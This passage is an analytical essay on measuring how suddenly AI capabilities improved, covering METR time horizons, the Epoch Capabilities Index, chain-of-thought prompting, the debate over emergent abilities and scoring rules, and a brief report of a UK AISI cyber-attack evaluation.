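The argument about the *Great Eastern* worked because the known trend was below the missing one and nearly met it just before the jump. For few-shot learning, most of the known scores come from fine-tuned systems, which usually scored far above prompted ones. On CoQA, the best fine-tuned system scored 90.7 by 2020, while GPT-2 had scored 55 without training on the task. Prompted models could have been improving quickly or hardly at all while staying below the fine-tuned scores, so those scores do not usefully limit how fast prompted models were improving.

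The bottom of a test's scale is sometimes more useful, because no earlier score can be below it. GPT-2 scored 4.1 percent on Natural Questions with examples in its prompt, so the linear rate over the eight months from GPT-1's release to GPT-2's was at most about half a point a month. GPT-3 scored 25.8 points higher than GPT-2, a gain that would have taken at least 50 months at that rate. It came out fifteen months after GPT-2, so it was at least 35 months ahead of the linear trend. An exponential trend that starts near zero can be arbitrarily steep, so with that trend we can conclude only that GPT-3 was less than fifteen months behind.

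The method works better when the measure includes every way of learning from a fixed number of labelled examples. On RTE, a two-choice test of whether one sentence follows from another, guessing scores about 50 percent. The better of the two systems from June 2018 scored 61.7 percent with all 2,490 training examples, and a system with only 32 would probably have done no better. The missing 2018 score for 32 examples was therefore probably between 50 and 61.7 percent.

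Schick and Schütze's pattern training later gave ALBERT a score of 67.2 percent with 32 examples. If someone had obtained this score when the method appeared in January 2020, GPT-3's 69.0 percent in May would have been between two months behind a linear trend and two months ahead of it. The result is similar if progress is measured by the number of labelled examples needed, because pattern training had already cut that number to 32 and GPT-3 did not clearly lower it further.

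This result is precise only because ALBERT's score was well above the 2018 ceiling. If ALBERT had scored 62 percent, GPT-3's lead could be anything from seven months to more than 36 years, since almost all the earlier progress might have come before 2018. A five-point difference is plausible, since ALBERT's average over three tasks varied by more than four points between random sets of examples. The calculation also covers only one small dataset. It applies to learning from 32 examples by any method, so it doesn't limit how suddenly models became able to learn from examples in a prompt.

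## Can old models be scored on new tests?

Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a trend that nobody recorded by scoring old models on new tests. For example, they can give a 2019 model a test written in 2025 and record the score under 2019. This method, called retrospective scoring, requires a working copy of the old model and a test with some questions easy enough for that model to answer.

The best-known example comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without help. In March 2025 it introduced the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person needs. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

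METR's values go back to GPT-2. Few benchmarks could cover that range, because GPT-2 would score zero on a test hard enough for a 2025 model. Rein, one of the researchers, explained in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that human time works as a common unit. Questions in the language benchmarks of the 2010s take people a few seconds, and current software tasks take them hours.

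### How METR fits a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks. HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks that take people between one minute and thirty hours, supplied 97 of them, and seven were machine learning research problems of about eight hours each. The researchers wrote the other 66, which take people between one and thirty seconds, so that they could measure models from before 2023. In one of these, the model must choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password, given only their names.

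The researchers then timed people doing the tasks. Contractors with about five years' experience on average did the longer tasks, and METR's own staff did the short ones. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. The researchers used estimates for 21 tasks that had no timings.

Each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

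chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and β that best match the successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

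Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 minutes and a β of 0.86, which is typical of METR's models. The formula gives it an 80 percent chance on an eight-minute task and a 12 percent chance on one that takes nearly seven hours.

Finally, the researchers plotted the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

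### How METR tested GPT-2 and GPT-3

On the longer tasks, a model works through a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results. GPT-2 could not use METR's scaffold because it could not take in enough text at once. The researchers therefore gave it a prompt with a few examples for the short tasks and assigned it a score of zero on all the longer ones. They thought this reasonable because GPT-3, a far more capable model, had scored zero on the longer tasks.

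The filled-in zeros hardly affect GPT-2's horizon. If GPT-2's success rate falls with task length about as steeply as that of later models, a two-second horizon already implies only about a 2 percent chance of success on a four-minute task.

GPT-3's scores of zero are real results, but they partly reflect formatting errors. In one run, the model kept writing its commands in the wrong format after a reminder from the scaffold to put them inside a particular kind of bracket, and none of them ran.

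OpenAI had also withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by then, so the researchers tested two replacements that OpenAI had advertised as equivalent, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They entered the replacements' scores under the original models' release dates. The horizons and intervals below come from METR's data as republished in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Short tasks solved | HCAST tasks solved | Time horizon | 95% interval |
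|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | Not run, entered as 0 | 2 seconds | 0 to 8 seconds |
| GPT-3 (replacement) | 65% | 0% | 9 seconds | 4 to 15 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 (replacement) | 95% | 1% | 36 seconds | 14 to 59 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 23% | 5.4 minutes | 2.5 to 9.7 minutes |

Some of the short tasks offer four choices, so a model can get a quarter of those right by guessing. The formula doesn't correct for guessing, which probably lengthens the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Kwa and colleagues found that this made no meaningful difference to their overall results.

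GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds falls in the gap between the short tasks, which take up to 30 seconds, and the HCAST tasks, which start at one minute. The estimate comes from the model solving nearly every task below the gap and almost none above it.

People's times also cover slightly different work on the two sides of the gap. The timer for a short task covered only reading the question and answering it. On tasks of five to fifteen minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This difference may account for part of the increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

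### Was GPT-4 ahead of the rebuilt trend?

METR's series starts with GPT-2, so it has only one score before GPT-3. That is too few to calculate GPT-3's lead, and somebody would have to run GPT-1 on the short tasks to fix this. GPT-4 has three earlier scores. Taking the exponential trend from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, the years-of-progress formula gives

ln(5.36 / 0.60) / (ln(0.60 / 0.04) / 3.08) − 1.0 = 1.5 years

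with horizons in minutes and 3.08 years between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was about eighteen months early, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity. A linear trend would put it 25 years ahead, but METR found that a straight line fits the horizons from 2019 to 2025 badly and an exponential fits them well. Retrospective scoring helps here because it supplies enough points to choose between the two.

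The estimate that GPT-4 was eighteen months ahead of the earlier trend depends on several uncertain inputs. If half of the human time on tasks near GPT-4's horizon went to instructions, and its real horizon was half as long, the lead would be between eight and nine months. If GPT-2's horizon was eight seconds, the top of its interval, the lead would be 3.4 years. If GPT-2's horizon was almost zero, the earlier trend would be extremely steep and GPT-4 would be up to a year behind it.

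The date assigned to a model also affects whether it counts toward the earlier trend. METR uses the date a model was first announced, but Epoch AI lists GPT-2 under November 2019, when OpenAI released the largest version, and GPT-3.5 under September 2023, when its replacement came out. The September date puts GPT-3.5 after GPT-4, which removes it from the trend before GPT-4.

| Date for GPT-2 | Date for GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 compared with trend |
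|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | March 2022 | 18 months ahead |
| November 2019 | March 2022 | 11 months ahead |
| February 2019 | September 2023 | 8 months ahead |
| November 2019 | September 2023 | 15 months behind |

METR's dates suit the question better because they are closer to when each ability first existed. All four answers are much less than ten years, so this series is fairly good evidence that GPT-4 was not a substantial discontinuity in software tasks.

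### Where the time horizon stops being reliable

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added the warning on 8 May 2026, together with a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an expanded set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR has human timings for only five of the 31 and uses estimates for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates, by one approach, that correcting for errors in human times would shorten the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

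The expansion also changed the scores of old models. METR's value for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and its value for the November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The new values lie within or just below the old intervals, but they shorten the doubling time of horizons since 2023 from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 days on the new ones.

METR re-ran only 14 of its 33 models. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed large changes to the scaffold, and it added their old values to the new series. With GPT-4's new value, the lead over the trend falls from eighteen months to about twelve, but that calculation compares scores from two different sets of tasks.

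A horizon for software tasks is a poor substitute for a trend in another ability. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks without running new experiments. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, while those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Finding a trend for learning from examples in a prompt would require building a separate set of tasks.

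### Placing models on one scale

Re-running old models is expensive and sometimes impossible. Epoch AI instead combines scores from different tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index uses an arbitrary scale that sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to these two.

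The method is item response theory, which psychologists developed so that they could compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. METR's formula has the same form but uses human time in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI has to estimate it from the models' scores.

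WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so scores on it should differ more between models near that difficulty. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39 percent and a model at 150 should score 59 percent. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25 and 72 percent.

#### Why the tests must overlap

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty. Suppose old models took only old tests and new models took only new tests. Adding 50 points to the capability of every new model and to the difficulty of every new test would leave the expected scores unchanged. The data therefore could not show whether the new models were 5 or 55 points better than the old ones.

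One shared test removes this freedom. Rearranging the formula gives capability minus difficulty as the logit of the score (the logarithm of its odds) divided by the slope α. If an old model scores 12 percent and a new one 73 percent on a test with a slope of 0.1, the result is about −20 for the old model and +10 for the new one, so they are 30 points apart. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models can be compared even if they never took the same benchmark. For example, if a model from 2021 shares a test with a model from 2023, and the 2023 model shares a different test with one from 2025, all three fit on one scale.

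#### Why a model with only zeros has no place

A score of zero would require a capability infinitely far below the test's difficulty. If a model scores zero on every test, any sufficiently low capability estimate fits its results about equally well, so the scores set an upper limit on its capability but no lower limit.

Epoch AI's fitting procedure cannot handle an exact zero, so it replaces scores below 0.1 percent with 0.1 percent. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, that score alone would put a model about 86 points below the benchmark's difficulty, while a replacement of 1 percent would put it 57 points below. To avoid such arbitrary results, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent after adjustment. If a model qualifies, the fit also uses its scores near zero.

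Capability estimates are very uncertain for models that score close to the floor. OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model from 2022, has an estimated capability of 50, with a 90 percent interval from 10 to 119. Before April 2024 the best models gained about eight points a year, so the interval covers about thirteen years of progress, which is more than the threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI models, *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rates each model on four skills instead of one. If a model suddenly became good at one new kind of task, it would do unexpectedly well on a few benchmarks, but an index that combines 41 benchmarks would rise only slightly.

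### Looking for a change of slope

With models on one scale, researchers can check whether progress sped up at some date. A speed-up makes the trend line steeper from that date on, and it can happen without a jump, which is one model scoring far above the earlier line.

Epoch AI ran such a test on 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the models that set a new record on the index, which left 17 points. It then compared a single straight line through these points with two lines that meet at a break. To find the break, a program tried 5,000 dates and picked the one that left the smallest errors.

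The best date for the break between the two lines was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, that penalise extra parameters. Lower values are better on both.

| | One line | Two lines |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The researchers repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamplings of the record points. Two lines scored better in 90 percent of them by AIC and in about 80 percent by BIC. That is decent evidence of a change, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90 percent interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch AI found a similar change in METR's time horizons, with a speed-up of 40 percent in October 2024.

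On the fitted lines, the best model in November 2025 was about 1.4 years ahead of the old trend. That lead built up over nineteen months and did not depend on any one model being far ahead.

Two rebuilt scales can disagree, as they do for GPT-4. It scored 125.8 on the index, 7.2 points above GPT-3.5 a year earlier, a gain slightly below the 8.3 points a year that Epoch AI fitted to that period. On METR's scale, GPT-4 was eighteen months ahead of the trend. The index combines many kinds of test, while METR's tasks are mostly software work, so the scales may disagree because GPT-4 improved more in software than elsewhere. The index values before 2023 are also very uncertain.

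Epoch AI's break test did not compare the two lines with a smooth curve that steepens gradually, which might fit as well. Epoch AI acknowledges in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, its summary of the research behind the index, that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single break. METR's data raise a similar difficulty. According to *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable trends fit the time horizons equally well and agree about the past but disagree strongly about the future. A new model's lead depends on a trend extended forward, so the choice of trend matters most for the newest models.

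The test also cannot cover GPT-3, because Epoch AI found only two usable record points from 2019 and 2020 and started its analysis in December 2021.

### Abilities that people found later

A test score depends on both the model and the prompt, so a better prompt can raise an old model's score long after its release. A clear example is chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described in 2022. They took ordinary few-shot prompts and wrote out the solution steps before each answer, and the models then wrote out steps of their own.

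They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words, with eight examples in the prompt:

| Model | Answers only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| text-davinci-002 (successor to GPT-3) | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM (Google) | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| code-davinci-002 (successor to GPT-3) | 19.7% | 63.1% |

Both columns show results from the same weights. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that examples weren't necessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's score on the same test from 10.4 to 40.7 percent.

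A model can therefore gain an ability before anyone measures it. Google announced LaMDA in 2021, but its recorded score that year would have been less than half of what it reached with written steps. It is less clear how well the GPT-3 of 2020 would have done, because OpenAI had trained both successors further.

A researcher who rebuilds a trend has to choose which prompts to use. Giving every model the best prompts known today shows what the old weights could do, and is better for judging whether a new model itself is a leap. Giving each model the prompts of its own period shows what people could get from it at the time. Mixing the two approaches is misleading for the same reason as the changes of set-up on ARC-AGI-3.

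Better prompts don't help all models equally. Wei and colleagues found that prompting models to write out their reasoning steps helped mainly the largest ones, and that small models often did worse because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. Re-testing a family of models with this kind of prompt can therefore make the largest one stand out more than before.

METR's results show a smaller effect of the same kind. When METR changed the scaffold but kept the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. METR took this as evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. Kwa and colleagues had also spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting their set-up to each of two newer models, o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the others. The older models might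 have done better with the same attention, which would make the real trend less steep than the published one.

### Leaked tests and withdrawn models

A model that finished training before a test existed cannot have seen the questions, but a later model may have. Comparing their scores can therefore make recent progress look faster than it was. METR keeps most of its tasks private for this reason.

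Private tasks do not remove the risk completely. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, which the best models of 2025 had reached. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could train a model on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the case for exponential progress also rests on the six-year trend and on similar trends in other data. This defends the general trend well, but it is weaker support for any single model's lead, which can depend on a handful of tasks.

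Outside researchers cannot re-test the original GPT-3, text-davinci-002 or code-davinci-002 with newer prompts or on newer tasks, because OpenAI no longer offers these models. METR ran its new tasks on an early GPT-4 and on o1-preview before OpenAI retired them. GPT-2 remains available because OpenAI published its weights. An index like Epoch AI's can still use a withdrawn model's existing scores, but those scores reflect the prompts and settings used at the time.

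## Does the scoring rule create the sudden appearance?

Anyone who rebuilds a trend from old models still has to choose a scoring rule. If only complete answers earn credit, a model that gets nine of ten digits right scores the same as one that writes nonsense. Some abilities that seem to have no earlier trend may therefore have been improving for years without any change in the published scores. Researchers have debated this since 2022, mostly under the name "emergent abilities".

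### Abilities that appear with size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. For few-shot prompting, this means that scores stay near guessing up to some model size and then rise well above it. It follows, they argue, that nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the scores of the smaller models. Their list of examples includes these:

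| Task | Model family | Size at which the ability appeared (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7.1 billion |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| School mathematics with written steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | Gopher | 280 billion |
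| WiC, the word-meaning test | PaLM | 540 billion |

Many other examples come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks written by many contributors. Two of the researchers sorted 210 of these tasks by hand. They judged 67 to be emergent, of which 25 emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with the later PaLM models. Scores on 58 tasks rose smoothly with model size, no model beat guessing on 45, and the other 40 fitted none of these groups. The researchers found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Arithmetic is the best-known example of emergence, but a fairly low share of the arithmetic tasks were emergent.

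The scale at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On a BIG-bench arithmetic test, GPT-3 models began to do better than guessing with about a fifth of the training computation that LaMDA models needed. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing, while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this.

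### From model size to dates

Wei and colleagues' charts have training computation or model size on the horizontal axis, while the years-of-progress measure uses dates. Results that form a smooth curve when plotted against one can show a jump when plotted against the other.

Suppose the largest model doubles in size every year and a test score rises by five points with each doubling, so the trend is five points a year. A year after the last record, somebody releases a model a hundred times as large as the previous record holder. That is 6.6 doublings, so the score rises by 33 points. This is 6.6 years of progress in one year, which puts the model 5.6 years ahead of trend. On a chart of score against size, with size on a logarithmic scale, the new score lies exactly on the old line.

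GPT-3 is 117 times the size of GPT-2, but model size had already grown at almost the same monthly rate between GPT-1 and GPT-2. So a score that rose steadily with each doubling of model size would have stayed roughly on trend.

The smaller models in the GPT-3 paper allow a rough check, with the 125-million-parameter model standing in for GPT-1 (June 2018) and the 1.3-billion-parameter model for GPT-2 (February 2019). GPT-3 is two or three months behind a linear trend through those two models' scores on TriviaQA, where scores rose steadily with model size, but about 130 years ahead on three-digit addition, where scores jumped.

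The two calculations use the same dates and model sizes, so their results differ because of the shape of the addition curve. The 130-year figure is fragile because it depends on a difference of eight correct answers out of 2,000 between the two small models. Still, it would pass AI Impacts' hundred-year threshold for a large discontinuity, so it matters whether the scoring rule produced the curve's shape.

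### Ten digits right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that it often does. Their explanation starts from exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if every part of an answer is right. If a model gets each of *L* digits right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the probability of a perfect answer is

p^L

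For a ten-digit answer, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 takes the exact-match score from 0.1 to 35 percent. Here is an invented series in which the best model's accuracy on single digits rises by ten points every year:

| Year | Single digits right | Ten-digit answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |

The fifth model is exactly on a linear trend when we count digits but almost six years ahead of it when we count whole answers, although the models' progress is the same in both cases.

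With an exponential trend, scoring by digit and scoring by whole answer give the same result in years, provided that errors are independent and no score is zero. If *p* is the accuracy per digit, the accuracy on a whole ten-digit answer is p^10, and its logarithm is ten times the logarithm of *p*. The factor of ten appears in both the gain and the yearly rate, so it cancels. The fifth model is three months behind trend under either scoring rule. The choice of rule therefore mostly distorts calculations that assume a linear trend.

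The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the accuracy on each digit, which for a three-digit answer is the cube root of the exact-match score. The smaller versions of GPT-3 with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters got about 1 and 8 percent of three-digit additions right, and the full-size model got 80 percent. Their estimated accuracies per digit are 21, 44 and 93 percent.

By this estimate, single-digit accuracy rose only from 11 to 21 percent across the six smallest models, while model size grew more than fiftyfold. Accuracy then more than doubled when size doubled. The scoring rule therefore explains part of the jump, but a clear bend in the curve remains. With the same stand-ins for GPT-1 and GPT-2, GPT-3's lead over a linear trend falls from about 130 years to seven under this estimate. Its lead over an exponential trend is about sixteen months on either measure.

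These conversions are rough because some sums have four digits, a token can cover several digits, and a model that fails to carry a one may get several digits wrong at once. If a model wrote the whole answer as one token, exact match would add no distortion.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe a similar effect for multiple-choice questions, which usually give full credit if the model assigns the right answer the highest probability and none otherwise. On a question with two options, a model whose probability for the right answer rises from 0.30 to 0.48 still scores zero. A further rise to 0.52 raises its score to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that if a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, but the benchmark records only whether that score has passed a threshold, the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1.

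The Brier score avoids the threshold. For two options, Schaeffer and colleagues define it as the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right answer, so lower is better. The three probabilities above give scores of 0.49, 0.27 and 0.23. Most of the improvement comes before the model gets any credit under the usual rule.

### Tests on GPT-3 and BIG-bench

To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two solved examples and asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones.

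On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens a person would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as the formula predicts.

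These results show that the small models had some ability to do arithmetic. They are weaker evidence that progress was steady, because there are only four models and the largest is 26 times the size of the next largest.

The researchers checked which BIG-bench scoring rules produced emergent abilities. At most five of 39 did, and two of those, exact match and the usual multiple-choice rule, accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities on a hand-made list. This fits their explanation, but the 92 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench tasks use those two rules. If most do, most emergent abilities would appear under them whatever the cause.

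A more direct test used the published outputs of the LaMDA models. On multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's accuracy had jumped, the Brier score improved smoothly. The two curves differed only in the scoring rule.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created jumps in image recognition, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. In a family of small networks, the larger ones were steadily better at recognising handwritten digits. When the researchers gave credit only for getting every image in a group right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose this way. The researchers say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

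"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also points out that BIG-bench, with about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, offers some 88,000 combinations, so a few would show an apparent jump by chance.

### Linearity and breakthroughness

Researchers can disagree about which curves are sudden. Wei and colleagues list a BIG-bench task about the periodic table among the tasks on which performance improves smoothly, while Schaeffer and colleagues use it as an example of a published emergent ability. The BIG-bench paper had tried to quantify such judgments with two scores. Linearity is high when performance improves reliably with model size, and breakthroughness is high when models can do a task only above some size.

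Schaeffer and colleagues use the second score under the name "emergence score". If the models are in order of size, and a step is the difference between one model's score and the next, its formula is

breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. The median ignores one or two huge steps, so a curve that is flat and then leaps has a large total gain and a tiny typical step.

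Eight equally spaced scores would give a breakthroughness of 7. The scores of the eight GPT-3 models give 6.9 on TriviaQA and about 320 on three-digit addition. Taking the cube roots of the addition scores lowers breakthroughness to about 25, which is still well above 7.

The formula has the same weakness as the years-of-progress measure, because it also divides by the size of earlier changes. In the addition scores, the median step is a quarter of a percentage point, or five questions out of 2,000. If most of the small models had scored exactly the same, breakthroughness would be infinite. The formula also doesn't account for how far apart the models are in size, so the thirteenfold increase to GPT-3 counts as one step, like the twofold increase before it. A high value identifies a curve worth examining, but it doesn't show whether the ability, the scoring rule or a gap between model sizes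 caused the jump.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Before Schaeffer's paper appeared, Wei and colleagues had tried every scoring rule that BIG-bench provided on three of its tasks that require written answers. The rules included BLEU and ROUGE, which give credit for partly matching text, and the jumps remained under all of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and one form of ROUGE are themselves sharp. In their simulations, raising the chance of an error on each token from 5 to 10 percent made both scores fall steeply. BLEU can give zero to a perfect three-word answer because it also looks for matching runs of four words. A jump that remains under these two rules is therefore weak evidence that the ability itself appeared suddenly.

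In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) took versions of their models saved during training and tested them on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese. They plotted the results against training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, rather than model size. Scores stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved. This happened with ordinary accuracy and with two smoother scoring rules, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score.

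Plotting performance against loss puts models of different sizes, trained for different lengths of time, on one scale, but it may exaggerate a bend. As loss falls, each further reduction of the same size usually takes a larger multiple of the computation, so a gradual improvement per doubling of computation can look steep when plotted against loss. This could partly reconcile the finding with the smooth Brier scores for LaMDA, though the two studies also used different models and tasks. A threshold in loss is useful for predicting dates only once its value is known, when a forecaster could extend the historical trend in loss to reach it.

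*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares many small models trained in the same way from different random starting weights. On an addition task that tests generalisation to different lengths, the results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with each model's loss on the worst token of each answer, a measure with no threshold.

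If increasing a model's size only makes it more likely to end up in the better cluster, the average over many training runs could rise smoothly even though each model either acquires the ability or does not. A company usually trains only one model at its largest size, so its published results could jump or stay flat because of chance in that single run. Changing the scoring rule would not remove this effect.

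Small models also lack the structure that some tasks require. A transformer processes its input in a series of layers, and *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a very strong argument against calling emergent abilities a mirage. The result proves that real thresholds can exist, but it is much less informative about arithmetic or exam questions. Nobody has identified a minimum number of layers for those, and even the smallest GPT-3 models got a few sums right.

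Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with only 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text letter by letter. The words it produced changed abruptly early in training, although its loss fell smoothly. Hong and Hong regard this change as a real reorganisation, not an effect of scoring. But one of their measures counts correctly spelled words, which requires every letter to be right, so some of the abruptness may come from this exact-match rule.

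### Could anyone have used the smooth curve?

Partial credit helps a forecaster only if they can calculate later success from it in advance. In the invented ten-digit series, a forecaster who knew that accuracy per digit was rising by ten points a year, and that answers had ten digits, could have used the first three years to forecast 35 percent success in the fifth.

Wei and colleagues could not do the equivalent with real tasks. They measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-bench tasks. The loss improved even among the small models whose accuracy was no better than guessing, but they found nothing in the loss curves that they could have used to predict the size at which accuracy would rise. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss also fell faster from about the size where accuracy began to rise sharply.

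Schaeffer and colleagues recommend that forecasters use smooth measures or much larger test sets. That is sensible advice, but most of their own evidence consists of smooth curves drawn after the large models had been tested. Fitting a curve to known results shows less than predicting the large models' results from those of smaller models.

Users may also care only about complete answers. If a model adds 4,287 and 3,516 and writes 7,903, three of its four digits are right, but the answer is off by 100, so an accountant can't use it. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best measure depends on what people want, and they say they know of no research on whether people's own judgments have thresholds. A model that goes from 0.1 to 35 percent on whole answers may become useful quite suddenly even though its accuracy on individual digits grew steadily.

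In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti and colleagues (2025) ask whether an ability should still be called emergent if it jumps under a yes-or-no scoring rule but rises smoothly under a finer one. Researchers have not agreed on an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives few-shot translation as an example of an ability that appears suddenly, then notes that the suddenness is contested.

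Some of this disagreement is about what "emergence" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that a jump in scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and would reserve the term for cases where a network forms new, simpler internal representations that help it solve a task. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) argues that language models do have emergent properties like those of other complex systems, and that debates about scoring rules miss this. Neither position affects how a jump is converted into years of progress, which requires only scores and dates.

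### A simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran a test in 2026 that has scores of both kinds. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's computer network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not finished it in any of its attempts.

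If the score is the number of completed attempts, earlier models all score zero and the years formula gives an infinite jump. The average number of steps completed, however, was already rising. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. An earlier AISI study followed seven models over eighteen months. With a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, the average rose from 1.7 steps with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 with Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

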